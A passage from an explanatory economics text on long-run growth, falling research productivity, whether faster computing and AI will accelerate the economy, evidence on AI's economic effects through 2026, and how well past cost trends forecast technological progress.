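long-run growth = (σ·λ / β) · n = γ·n

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers. Doubling that number once makes people permanently richer and speeds up growth for a while, but growth then returns to γ·n. The result applies to the world or to a large group of advanced economies, since a small country like Singapore grows mostly by using ideas from elsewhere.

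Jones sets γ at about 1/3. If population grows by 1% a year, output per person then grows in the long run by 0.33% a year, a sixth of the historical US rate. If population stops growing, output per person eventually stops growing too.

Growth would take a long time to fade, however. Let σ and λ be 1 and β be 3, which makes γ equal to 1/3, and let ideas grow by 1% a year at first. With a constant number of researchers, the equation for ideas gives

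growth rate after t years = 1% / (1 + 0.03·t)

Growth falls to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after 100. Technology never stops improving, but after 100 years it is 59% better than at the start, while steady growth of 1% would have made it 172% better.

A shrinking population would limit how far technology could advance. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year in the same example, technology would never get more than 59% better than it was at the start. Jones calls this the "empty planet" scenario. Women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children in 2015–2020, too few to keep a population constant.

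### Why growth has exceeded its long-run rate

US growth of 2% a year is far above what the model allows in the long run. Jones estimates where it came from.

| Source of growth in US output per person since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of existing workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth, which supplies more researchers | 0.3 |
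| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Population growth is the only source of economic growth that can continue indefinitely. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but it has since levelled off. The share of people who do research can't exceed 100%, and the gains from using workers and machines better end once each is put to its best use. When growth from these other three sources ends, the overall rate should fall towards 0.3% a year.

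That figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. Jones chose the value of γ rather than deriving it from this breakdown. Studies of immigration's regional effects give values between 0.7 and 1.3, which would mean long-run growth of 0.7 to 1.3% a year with the same population growth. But these studies may overestimate γ, because some of a region's gain can come from businesses that would otherwise have grown elsewhere.

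The slowdown could also be a long way off. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. Jones thinks the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. If half of the resulting gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, so rich countries could add researchers too.

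Growth in research employment has slowed. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.8% in 2003–2018. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but some Chinese research helps China catch up without advancing the technological frontier.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues tested whether ideas really get harder to find. They defined research productivity as

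research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If a skilled worker earns $100,000 a year, an industry that spends $1 billion a year on research has 10,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money pays for equipment.

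"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the research effort behind Moore's law by adding up research spending at companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

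Other technologies improve more slowly, so comparing yearly declines can mislead. The exponent β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. The last column gives the number of researchers needed to keep the same percentage growth after productivity doubles. If researchers do not duplicate work, this is 2^β times the earlier number.

| Case | β | Researchers needed after one doubling |
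|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.2 | × 1.15 |
| US economy | 3 | × 8 |
| Corn and soybean yields | 6 to 7 | × 64 to × 128 |

By this measure, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly in chips than in any other case. Each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before, but over 21 doublings that compounds to an 18-fold increase. The difficulty rose much faster in farm research, where each 1% rise in corn yields makes the next 1% require about 6 or 7% more research.

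The estimate for chips ends in 2014, before the sharpest slowdown in transistor density. Growth in TSMC's logic density has since fallen from 44% a year to a planned 6 to 10%. If chipmakers do at least as much research as before, research productivity for density falls by a further factor of roughly four or more. Better packaging makes up for some of this decline, but only in the number of transistors per product.

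### The rising cost of chip factories

Chipmakers also spend more on each factory. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In 2015 Samsung was planning a plant for about $14 billion. If costs had doubled every four years from then, a leading factory would have cost about $80 billion by 2025.

The actual cost of a chip factory has risen more slowly. TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would invest $165 billion in Arizona, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. That is less than $28 billion per factory, so the cost has taken about a decade to double. The comparison is rough because building in Arizona costs more than in Taiwan.

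An expensive factory can still make cheap transistors if it makes enough of them, and factory cost per transistor fell for decades. Rock's law is therefore weaker evidence that progress is getting harder than the research figures are. But it means that a chipmaker needs ever larger sales to pay for a new factory, and few companies can afford one.

### What counts as research

Estimates of research productivity depend on counting researchers correctly, which is difficult. Jones notes that most measured research takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of American workers. Statistics usually leave out the work of starting a new kind of business. If companies once did a lot of research informally and later moved it into official research departments, the measured increase in researchers is too large.

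Such errors could explain part of the increase, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it. For the whole 18-fold rise in chip research to be a measurement error, uncounted research in 1971 would have to have been 17 times as large as counted research, and the 2014 figures would have to include all research of the kind missed in 1971. The US total is more prone to such errors because it combines many industries and includes periods with poor records.

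Some economists offer another explanation, which is that a growing economy makes more kinds of products and researchers have to divide their time among them. Each product could then improve at a steady rate with a steady number of researchers, even as total research rises. The case studies count against this, since research productivity also fell within single products such as corn and computer chips.

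### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the research productivity paper, questions whether steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. A 1% gain is a larger absolute improvement in an advanced technology than in a primitive one, so perhaps we should expect it to take more work.

Between 1971 and 2014, output per chip researcher fell if measured by percentage growth in transistors per chip, but rose if measured by the number of transistors added. The transistor count doubled about 21 times over that period, so a 1% gain added about two million times as many transistors at the end as at the start. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so a 1% gain still added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per researcher.

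Research productivity in the US economy fell whether improvements are measured in percentages or in absolute terms. With β at about 3, Jones calculates that even a fixed absolute improvement takes more research than it once did. Percentages are also the right unit for Bloom and colleagues' question, which was whether a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth.

### Growth by constant amounts

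Philippon finds that growth in total factor productivity is additive rather than exponential. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and is economists' usual proxy for technology. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since.

To test this, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US productivity data for 1947–1983 and used each to forecast productivity up to 2019. Both fitted the earlier data about equally well, but the straight line gave much better forecasts. The table illustrates the difference with a line that rises by 0.0245 a year and an exponential curve that meets it in 1947 and 1983.

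| Year | Constant amounts | Growth rate on the straight line | Constant percentage (1.8% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.3% | 1.88 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 3.54 |

The exponential curve ends 28% too high. There is no slowdown relative to the straight line, but an economist who expected constant percentage growth would see a puzzling one after 1983.

Philippon then repeated the test on data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and allowed the trend to change over time. The exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60% larger than the additive model's. Callum Jones and colleagues later compared the two models on US data up to 2022, updating the probability of each as new data arrived. The data up to 1960 did not show which model was better, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to 100%, even when its starting probability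 was low.

This is strong evidence against constant exponential growth in productivity, but it doesn't show that growth is exactly linear. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upward only slightly. They also compared the probabilities of only two kinds of model.

In Philippon's model, productivity growth is additive, but output per person rises by a larger amount each year because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines, which raise output further. The percentage growth rate of output per person still falls towards zero.

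The additive pattern is compatible with Charles Jones's model. If β is 3, productivity rises by a constant amount each year when the number of researchers grows twice as fast as productivity. On Philippon's straight line, productivity was growing by about 1.2% a year in the early 1990s and 1.0% around 2010, so the number of researchers would have had to grow by roughly 2.3% and then 1.9% a year. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003, which is only a loose match, and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, which is a good one.

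The two explanations imply different things about the future. Callum Jones and colleagues take their results to mean that β is close to 1, so a constant number of researchers is enough to keep adding the same amount every year. But this fits the past only if true research effort grew very little. If β is closer to 3 and the number of researchers stops growing, the yearly gains will shrink.

### Gordon and the great inventions

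In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the inventions of the century after 1870 were a one-time event. Electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine changed almost every part of daily life. A home can get running water for the first time only once, and travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet by about 1960 but has hardly become faster since. Gordon thinks computers changed a narrower part of life and raised productivity growth for only about a decade.

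The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* contrasts Gordon's talk of "the death of innovation" with the view of fellow economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen also thinks the United States has used up its easy gains, but expects it will "(eventually) feel better".

Philippon's results support part of Gordon's account. In 130 years of US data, he finds only one increase in the yearly productivity gain, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. But by his measure the yearly gain stayed the same after about 1970, when it should have shrunk if the great inventions had run out, so later inventions added as much each year as those of the 1950s. Percentage growth slowed because the yearly gain stayed constant while total productivity grew.

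Gordon's claim about the future is harder to test, because nobody can list future inventions. An economist in 1900 who knew only steam and railways might also have thought that the largest gains were over.

### Stagnation or explosive growth

The semi-endogenous model may also explain why growth stayed steady after the demographic transition broke the ideas feedback loop. Rich countries educated more people and moved a larger share of them into research, but this only made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

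Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to this kind of explanation, in which population growth ultimately drove recent growth in incomes. One reason is that the alternatives tend to depend on a coincidence. In a model where β is exactly 0, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever, but growth fades if β is slightly above 0 and explodes if it is slightly below. There is no obvious reason why β should be exactly 0, and the research productivity estimates suggest that it isn't.

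Because the United Nations expects population growth to slow substantially this century, Davidson concluded in 2021 that stagnation was highly plausible. He also considered explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human workers and researchers.

Jones's equations show how much automation this might take. If machines do a share α of research tasks, and people still produce all goods, long-run growth in technology is

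n / (β − α)

When α reaches β, the formula breaks down and growth explodes. If β were 2/3, automating two thirds of research would be enough. But if β is 3, as the US data suggest, α can't reach it, because the share of research done by machines can't exceed 1. With population growth of 1% a year, fully automating research would then raise growth only from 0.33% to 0.5%. To cause an explosion, machines would also have to take over the production of goods, so that more output could pay for more machines without more workers.

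Jones called full automation far-fetched in 2022, when AI could do much less research than it can now. Even with full automation, growth would explode only while better ideas remained to be found.

Economists who forecast growth have mostly expected neither extreme. In the survey that Davidson considered the most thorough, the average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. But the survey had no questions about AI or explosive growth, and it gave the experts past growth rates only for the twentieth century, when the feedback loop no longer operated in rich countries.

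Computers, lasers and DNA sequencers have automated parts of research for decades without speeding up economic growth. Jones suggests that the tasks that are still hard to automate may limit the pace of research as a whole. If a drug takes a year to design and ten years to test, for example, a machine that designs it in a day shortens the whole process by less than a tenth.

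## Does faster computing mean faster technological change?

The best-known argument that computing will speed up everything else is the law of accelerating returns, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil set out in a 2001 essay and in the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its three premises are that computing keeps improving as one technology replaces another, that other information technologies improve in the same way, and that technological progress as a whole follows them.

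### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil supported the first premise with a chart of computing power per dollar since 1900. The chart covers five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-shaped path, but the next took over before progress stopped. Kurzweil also thought the growth rate was rising. By his figures, the doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and one year by 2001.

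In Nordhaus's series of computing costs, computing power per dollar doubled fewer than four times between 1910 and 1950, or about once every 11 years. It has grown quickly but unevenly since then, so the series doesn't show a steadily shrinking doubling time.

To support the second premise, Kurzweil collected similar charts for data storage, internet traffic and the cost of reading DNA. Critics object that he chose series that fit. Such lists include technologies because they improved quickly, and leave out slower ones such as passenger travel, whose speed has hardly changed since about 1960. Cheaper information also doesn't always make a whole field more productive. Thorstad cites research showing that US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, although computing had become vastly cheaper.

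The third premise is that progress as a whole speeds up, because information technology spreads into more fields and each generation of tools helps people build the next. Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His main evidence was a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plotted the time between successive milestones against how long ago each happened, on two logarithmic axes, and the points fell close to a straight line.

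The way people choose milestones can produce such a line. Suppose a list has five events, which happened 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them shrink tenfold at each step, from 900,000 years to 900, and form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Anyone who knows the recent past in more detail than the distant past will tend to produce a list like this. If people in 1900 had chosen milestones in the same way, their chart would have shown the gaps shrinking toward 1900.

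Kurzweil combined 15 lists of events by other people and institutions to avoid being accused of choosing the events himself. This addresses his own bias but not a bias that all the compilers shared, so the chart is very weak evidence of acceleration. The third premise then depends on whether better computing produces proportionally better results.

### Exponential inputs and linear results

Computing power is an input, like fertiliser or steel, so its growth doesn't measure how much people gain from using it. People who argue that technological change will accelerate often treat the computing power of the human brain as a milestone. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, cites estimates of around 10^18 calculations a second. The fastest supercomputers passed that speed in 2022, and world output has since grown at its usual rate of about 3% a year.

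*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with results in five fields. The table shows how much results improved each time computing power grew tenfold.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 | 88% |
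| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F smaller | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. The US weather service's computing power grew by 48% a year, or tenfold about every six years. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, or about a third of a degree every five or six years.

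The structure of the problems helps explain this. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, a program must consider 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The leading European model's blocks shrank from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by this rule would take nearly 13,000 times as much computing.

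The five results are not equally reliable. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but found usable computing figures for only five systems. They planned to study four oil companies but had good enough data only for BP. They calculated the 43 points after removing a downward trend of 14 points a year that came as the easier oil ran out.

Software improved in the same years that computers got faster, so a simple comparison may credit computing power with some of the effect of better software. A modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer could have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, although IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him a few years later. But Deep Blue's engineers separately estimated that making the computer ten times faster was worth about 200 rating points, which suggests that, at least in chess, most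 of the measured effect comes from computing power itself.

Thorstad cites this study to argue against forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. If performance rises linearly while computing power rises exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in computing power. He adds that the transistor count of the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. He argues that anyone who rejects these measures should name a better one that grows exponentially.

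### Does the scale decide the answer?

Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, and chess shows this clearly. The Elo scale turns the difference between two players' ratings, d, into a predicted result:

odds = 10^(d/400)

Here the odds are the points a player wins for each point the opponent wins, with a draw giving half a point to each player. A gain of 242 rating points multiplies the odds by 10^0.605, or about 4. The next table shows a program that starts with the same rating as an opponent whose rating stays fixed.

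| Computing power | Rating advantage | Odds | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| × 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| × 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| × 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| × 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year from 1957 to 2019. This is linear growth in rating but exponential growth, at 24% a year, in the odds against a fixed opponent, while the share of points won against that opponent levels off. All three measures describe the same games, and nothing in chess makes one of them the true measure of skill.

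Thorstad's claim that performance grows linearly at best is therefore too strong. But even on the most favourable of these scales, ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by only four, and the growth rate of the odds does not rise over time. The example is consistent with fast progress but gives no evidence of acceleration.

Some newer measures of AI also have a natural unit. The research group METR, for example, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that newer models complete longer and longer tasks, but warn that such capabilities are hard to translate into real-world productivity. The value of what people can produce is the more useful scale for the pace of technological change in general.

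### When one input limits output

Suppose a firm sells forecasts, each of which takes an hour of computing followed by an hour of human judgement. If computers become ten times as fast, a forecast takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, and output rises by 82%. If they become 100 times as fast, a forecast takes 1.01 hours. Even infinitely fast computers could only double the firm's output, because the hour of judgement remains.

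Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ% more computing relative to labour. With σ above 1, the extra use outweighs the lower price, so a growing share of spending goes to computing. With σ below 1, that share shrinks. A standard formula for output Y from computing C and labour L, with equal weights, is

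Y = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The forecasting firm is the case with σ at 0.5. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C times L. The table keeps labour fixed at 1 and lets computing grow.

| Computing | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
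| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| Computing's share of income at 100 | 1% | 50% | 91% |

The same millionfold growth in computing power doubles output in one economy and multiplies it by 250,000 in another, so a chart of computing power alone can't show what will happen to the economy.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus showed that growth itself would speed up if σ stayed above 1. Computing would eventually account for nearly all production, and since computers are themselves products, more output would pay for more computers. Leaving out wear and tear, the growth rate of output would approach

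g = h + s·c·e^(h·t)

where h is the yearly rate at which computing improves, s is the share of output that people invest, and c is output per unit of capital at the start of this phase. The last term grows exponentially, so growth is superexponential. Output stays finite at every date, however, so this is not the finite-time singularity of a hyperbola. Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean economic growth above 20% a year.

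In his simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and σ is 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because total income grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

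If the US economy were on such a path, several statistics should already be moving in particular directions. Nordhaus checked six of them, mostly with data up to about 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | σ is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
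| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share rose, mainly because of intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Industries that use computers show hidden productivity gains | They showed no broad acceleration | Negative |

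Only two of the six tests were positive, both weakly. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the rate of increase since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to become as dominant.

Nordhaus also examined consumer spending, since people might spend ever more on goods that computing makes cheap. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to make up a slightly smaller share of the total over time. This worked against acceleration, though it slowed overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

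These tests are good evidence that computing had not caused an economic take-off by 2014, but weaker evidence about later decades, because σ can change. Software that helps accountants makes them more productive, but the number of accountants still limits output until software replaces them. In Nordhaus's example of aircraft, output per pilot doubles when a crew shrinks from two to one and becomes infinite when a drone needs no pilot.

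Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) extends the exercise with 12 indicators. In July 2026, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Output growth and productivity growth were neutral.

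Those two signals are less striking than their label suggests. The lab compares recent values with the range expected if each indicator had stayed around its 2010 level, so a slow trend that began long before modern AI can count as strong evidence. Both indicators were continuing such trends. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital grows faster than output, because a truly automated economy might get more output from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio of capital to output.

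### Weak links

Economists call the input that holds back the rest a weak link. A standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Kremer, who built the model of population and technology, also wrote the "O-ring theory" of economic development, in which one poor component can ruin a valuable product.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Jones adds, "But you and I are not 100 million times more productive". US output per person kept growing at about 2% a year over that period.

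Automation still contributed about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), divides US production into tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automating a task therefore brings a lasting benefit, because productivity in that task then grows faster. If machines account for a third of costs, a 3-point advantage adds about 1 point a year to overall productivity growth.

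But the gain from improving any one task has a limit. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If nothing could replace the other inputs, even an infinite supply of software would raise output by only about 2%. The limit is higher in the forecasting example because computing initially accounts for half the costs.

Growth speeds up only when machines take over the weak links, the tasks that limit everything else. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. For example, a computer can carry out a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

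How long the delay lasts depends on assumptions that past data hardly constrain. In Jones and Tonetti's paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Their fastest scenario extends the pace of Moore's law to every automated task and reaches growth of 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because automation may arrive sooner than even this scenario allows.

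One reason to expect faster automation is that speeding up the slowest step becomes more valuable as the other steps get faster. Once computing in the forecasting firm is 100 times as fast as at the start, doubling its speed again raises output by 0.5%, while doubling the speed of human judgement raises it by 98%. Companies would have a strong incentive to automate the judgement, but they may not be able to, and some delays come from clinical trials, construction or laws rather than a shortage of intelligence.

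### AI and the economy in late 2026

AI has advanced much faster than the economy. Carollo and colleagues mention the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI's contribution to research. They also say that AI coding tools are speeding up AI research. Many people would once have put these tasks among the hardest to automate.

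The most visible economic effect so far comes from building data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to US output. The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

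Furman's estimate covers the boost to demand from increased spending. A country could get the same kind of boost by building data centres that nobody used. Technological change should appear as higher productivity, which the estimate leaves out. Furman sees small signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

US productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year in 2007–2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026). The recent rate is close to the 2.2% average since 1947, so it is more a recovery from a slow period than a new acceleration. Carollo and colleagues find that most of the increase came before modern AI spread.

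A single quarter of growth is too noisy to show a change in the trend. The newest quarter's annualized growth rate is 4.9%, but it was first estimated at 3.6%, and growth over the full year was 2.4%.

Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity grew by only 0.07%, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series cited in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The series removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It also leaves out gains from additional equipment, which may include new computers, and one year's figure is uncertain. Still, it doesn't support the idea that AI has already transformed production.

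GDP leaves out some of AI's benefits because people get them free or cheaply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it. That is about 0.5% of US GDP, which is large for a new product but far too small to mean that GDP figures are missing an economic take-off.

Capital's share of income, one of Nordhaus's two positive signs, has kept rising. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. At the pace Nordhaus measured after 2000, the remaining 47.3% would take about 70 years to reach 80%.

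### A delay or a lasting bottleneck?

The effects so far may be small because of a delay like the one that followed electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in Philippon's data US productivity gains increased only around 1930. At first, factories often replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the building unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the work. Similarly, most firms in 2026 use AI lightly or not at all, and few have reorganised around it.

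The other explanation is that the remaining weak links will last. Even if firms adopt AI everywhere it helps, physical work, experiments, regulation or human trust may still limit what they can produce. AI would then continue to make newsworthy advances in mathematics and software while economic growth stayed near its usual rate.

Total productivity data can't yet show whether the problem is delay or a bottleneck, because both would produce small effects at first. Data on individual firms would be more useful. If the problem is delay, firms that reorganised early should pull steadily ahead of similar firms, and the gains should then spread. If the problem is a bottleneck, the gains of even the heaviest users of AI should level off, and a growing share of their costs should go to the tasks it can't do.

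Spending on the use of AI would be a second test. As the price of a given AI service falls, the share of national income spent on AI should keep rising if AI easily replaces other inputs, and should eventually fall if it does not. Spending on construction is a poor test because it reflects what investors expect customers to buy.

A third test is whether machines can produce more machines without much labour. The Stanford lab traces supply chains back to their start and calculates the share of a product's price that ultimately pays for capital rather than labour. In an economy that no longer needed labour, this share would approach 100%. In July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century.

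The delay explanation also needs a time limit, or no amount of slow growth could count against it. Electricity took almost fifty years to raise productivity, and the same delay for AI, counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, would last until about 2070. But AI is spreading faster than electricity did, so if heavy users still show no productivity gains, that would become hard to explain as delay well before then.

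## How well past trends have predicted later ones

Most forecasts of technology extend a past trend. Researchers can test how well this works by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to some earlier date and comparing it with what happened next.

### Forecasts from every past date

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost series for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, the natural logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a constant μ plus a random shock n:

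y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In the model statisticians call a random walk with drift, costs would fall exponentially without shocks, as in Moore's law. Shocks have lasting effects, so if costs jump one year, the next forecast starts from the higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

Each test forecast used only six years of costs. Farmer and Lafond averaged the five yearly changes to estimate μ, used it to project costs up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated this. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

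In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than its record looks back, most of the expected error comes from the trend estimate.

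Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Correcting for this multiplies the predicted squared error by about 1.9 at long horizons. The corrected model matched the growth of errors over almost the whole 20 years, although Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to fit those same errors.

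Solar panels show what the result means in practice. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over 33 years the logarithm of their cost had fallen by 0.10 a year, with K at 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

0.82 · e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

The squared error is 0.15² × 1.9 × (17 + 17²/33) = 1.10, so the error is 1.05. Going two errors either side of the forecast gives a range of about 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

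The next table shows how the typical forecast error grows for a technology as erratic as solar panels. An error of × 2 means that the actual cost is double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error with a 10-year record | Typical error with a 40-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | × 1.8 | × 1.6 |
| 10 | × 2.5 | × 2.1 |
| 20 | × 5.0 | × 3.1 |
| 40 | × 19 | × 6.3 |

Extrapolation is useful over ten years but very imprecise over forty. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, there was also some evidence that costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

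### Moore's law against Wright's law

A forecast based on time alone leaves out what people do to bring costs down. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that cost depends on experience. According to Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = a · Q^(−w)

Here Q is cumulative production, a is a constant, and w measures how quickly cost falls with experience.

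In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies by using earlier data to predict later data (hindcasting). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

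Moore's and Wright's laws perform almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, then Q = Q0 · e^(r·t), and Wright's law becomes

cost = a · Q0^(−w) · e^(−w·r·t)

This is Moore's law, with costs falling at the rate w·r. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38 and r at 0.318. Their product is 0.121, the same as the rate at which they found costs had fallen. Uneven production would help to separate the two laws, but cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out most of the variation.

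The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law matters once production slows. If yearly production of solar panels stopped growing, ten more years at a constant level would raise the total ever made to about 4.2 times its starting size, because each year's production had been roughly a third of everything made before. Over those ten years, Wright's law predicts a 42% fall in cost, while Moore's law predicts 70%. Over 20 years, the predicted falls are 53% and 91%.

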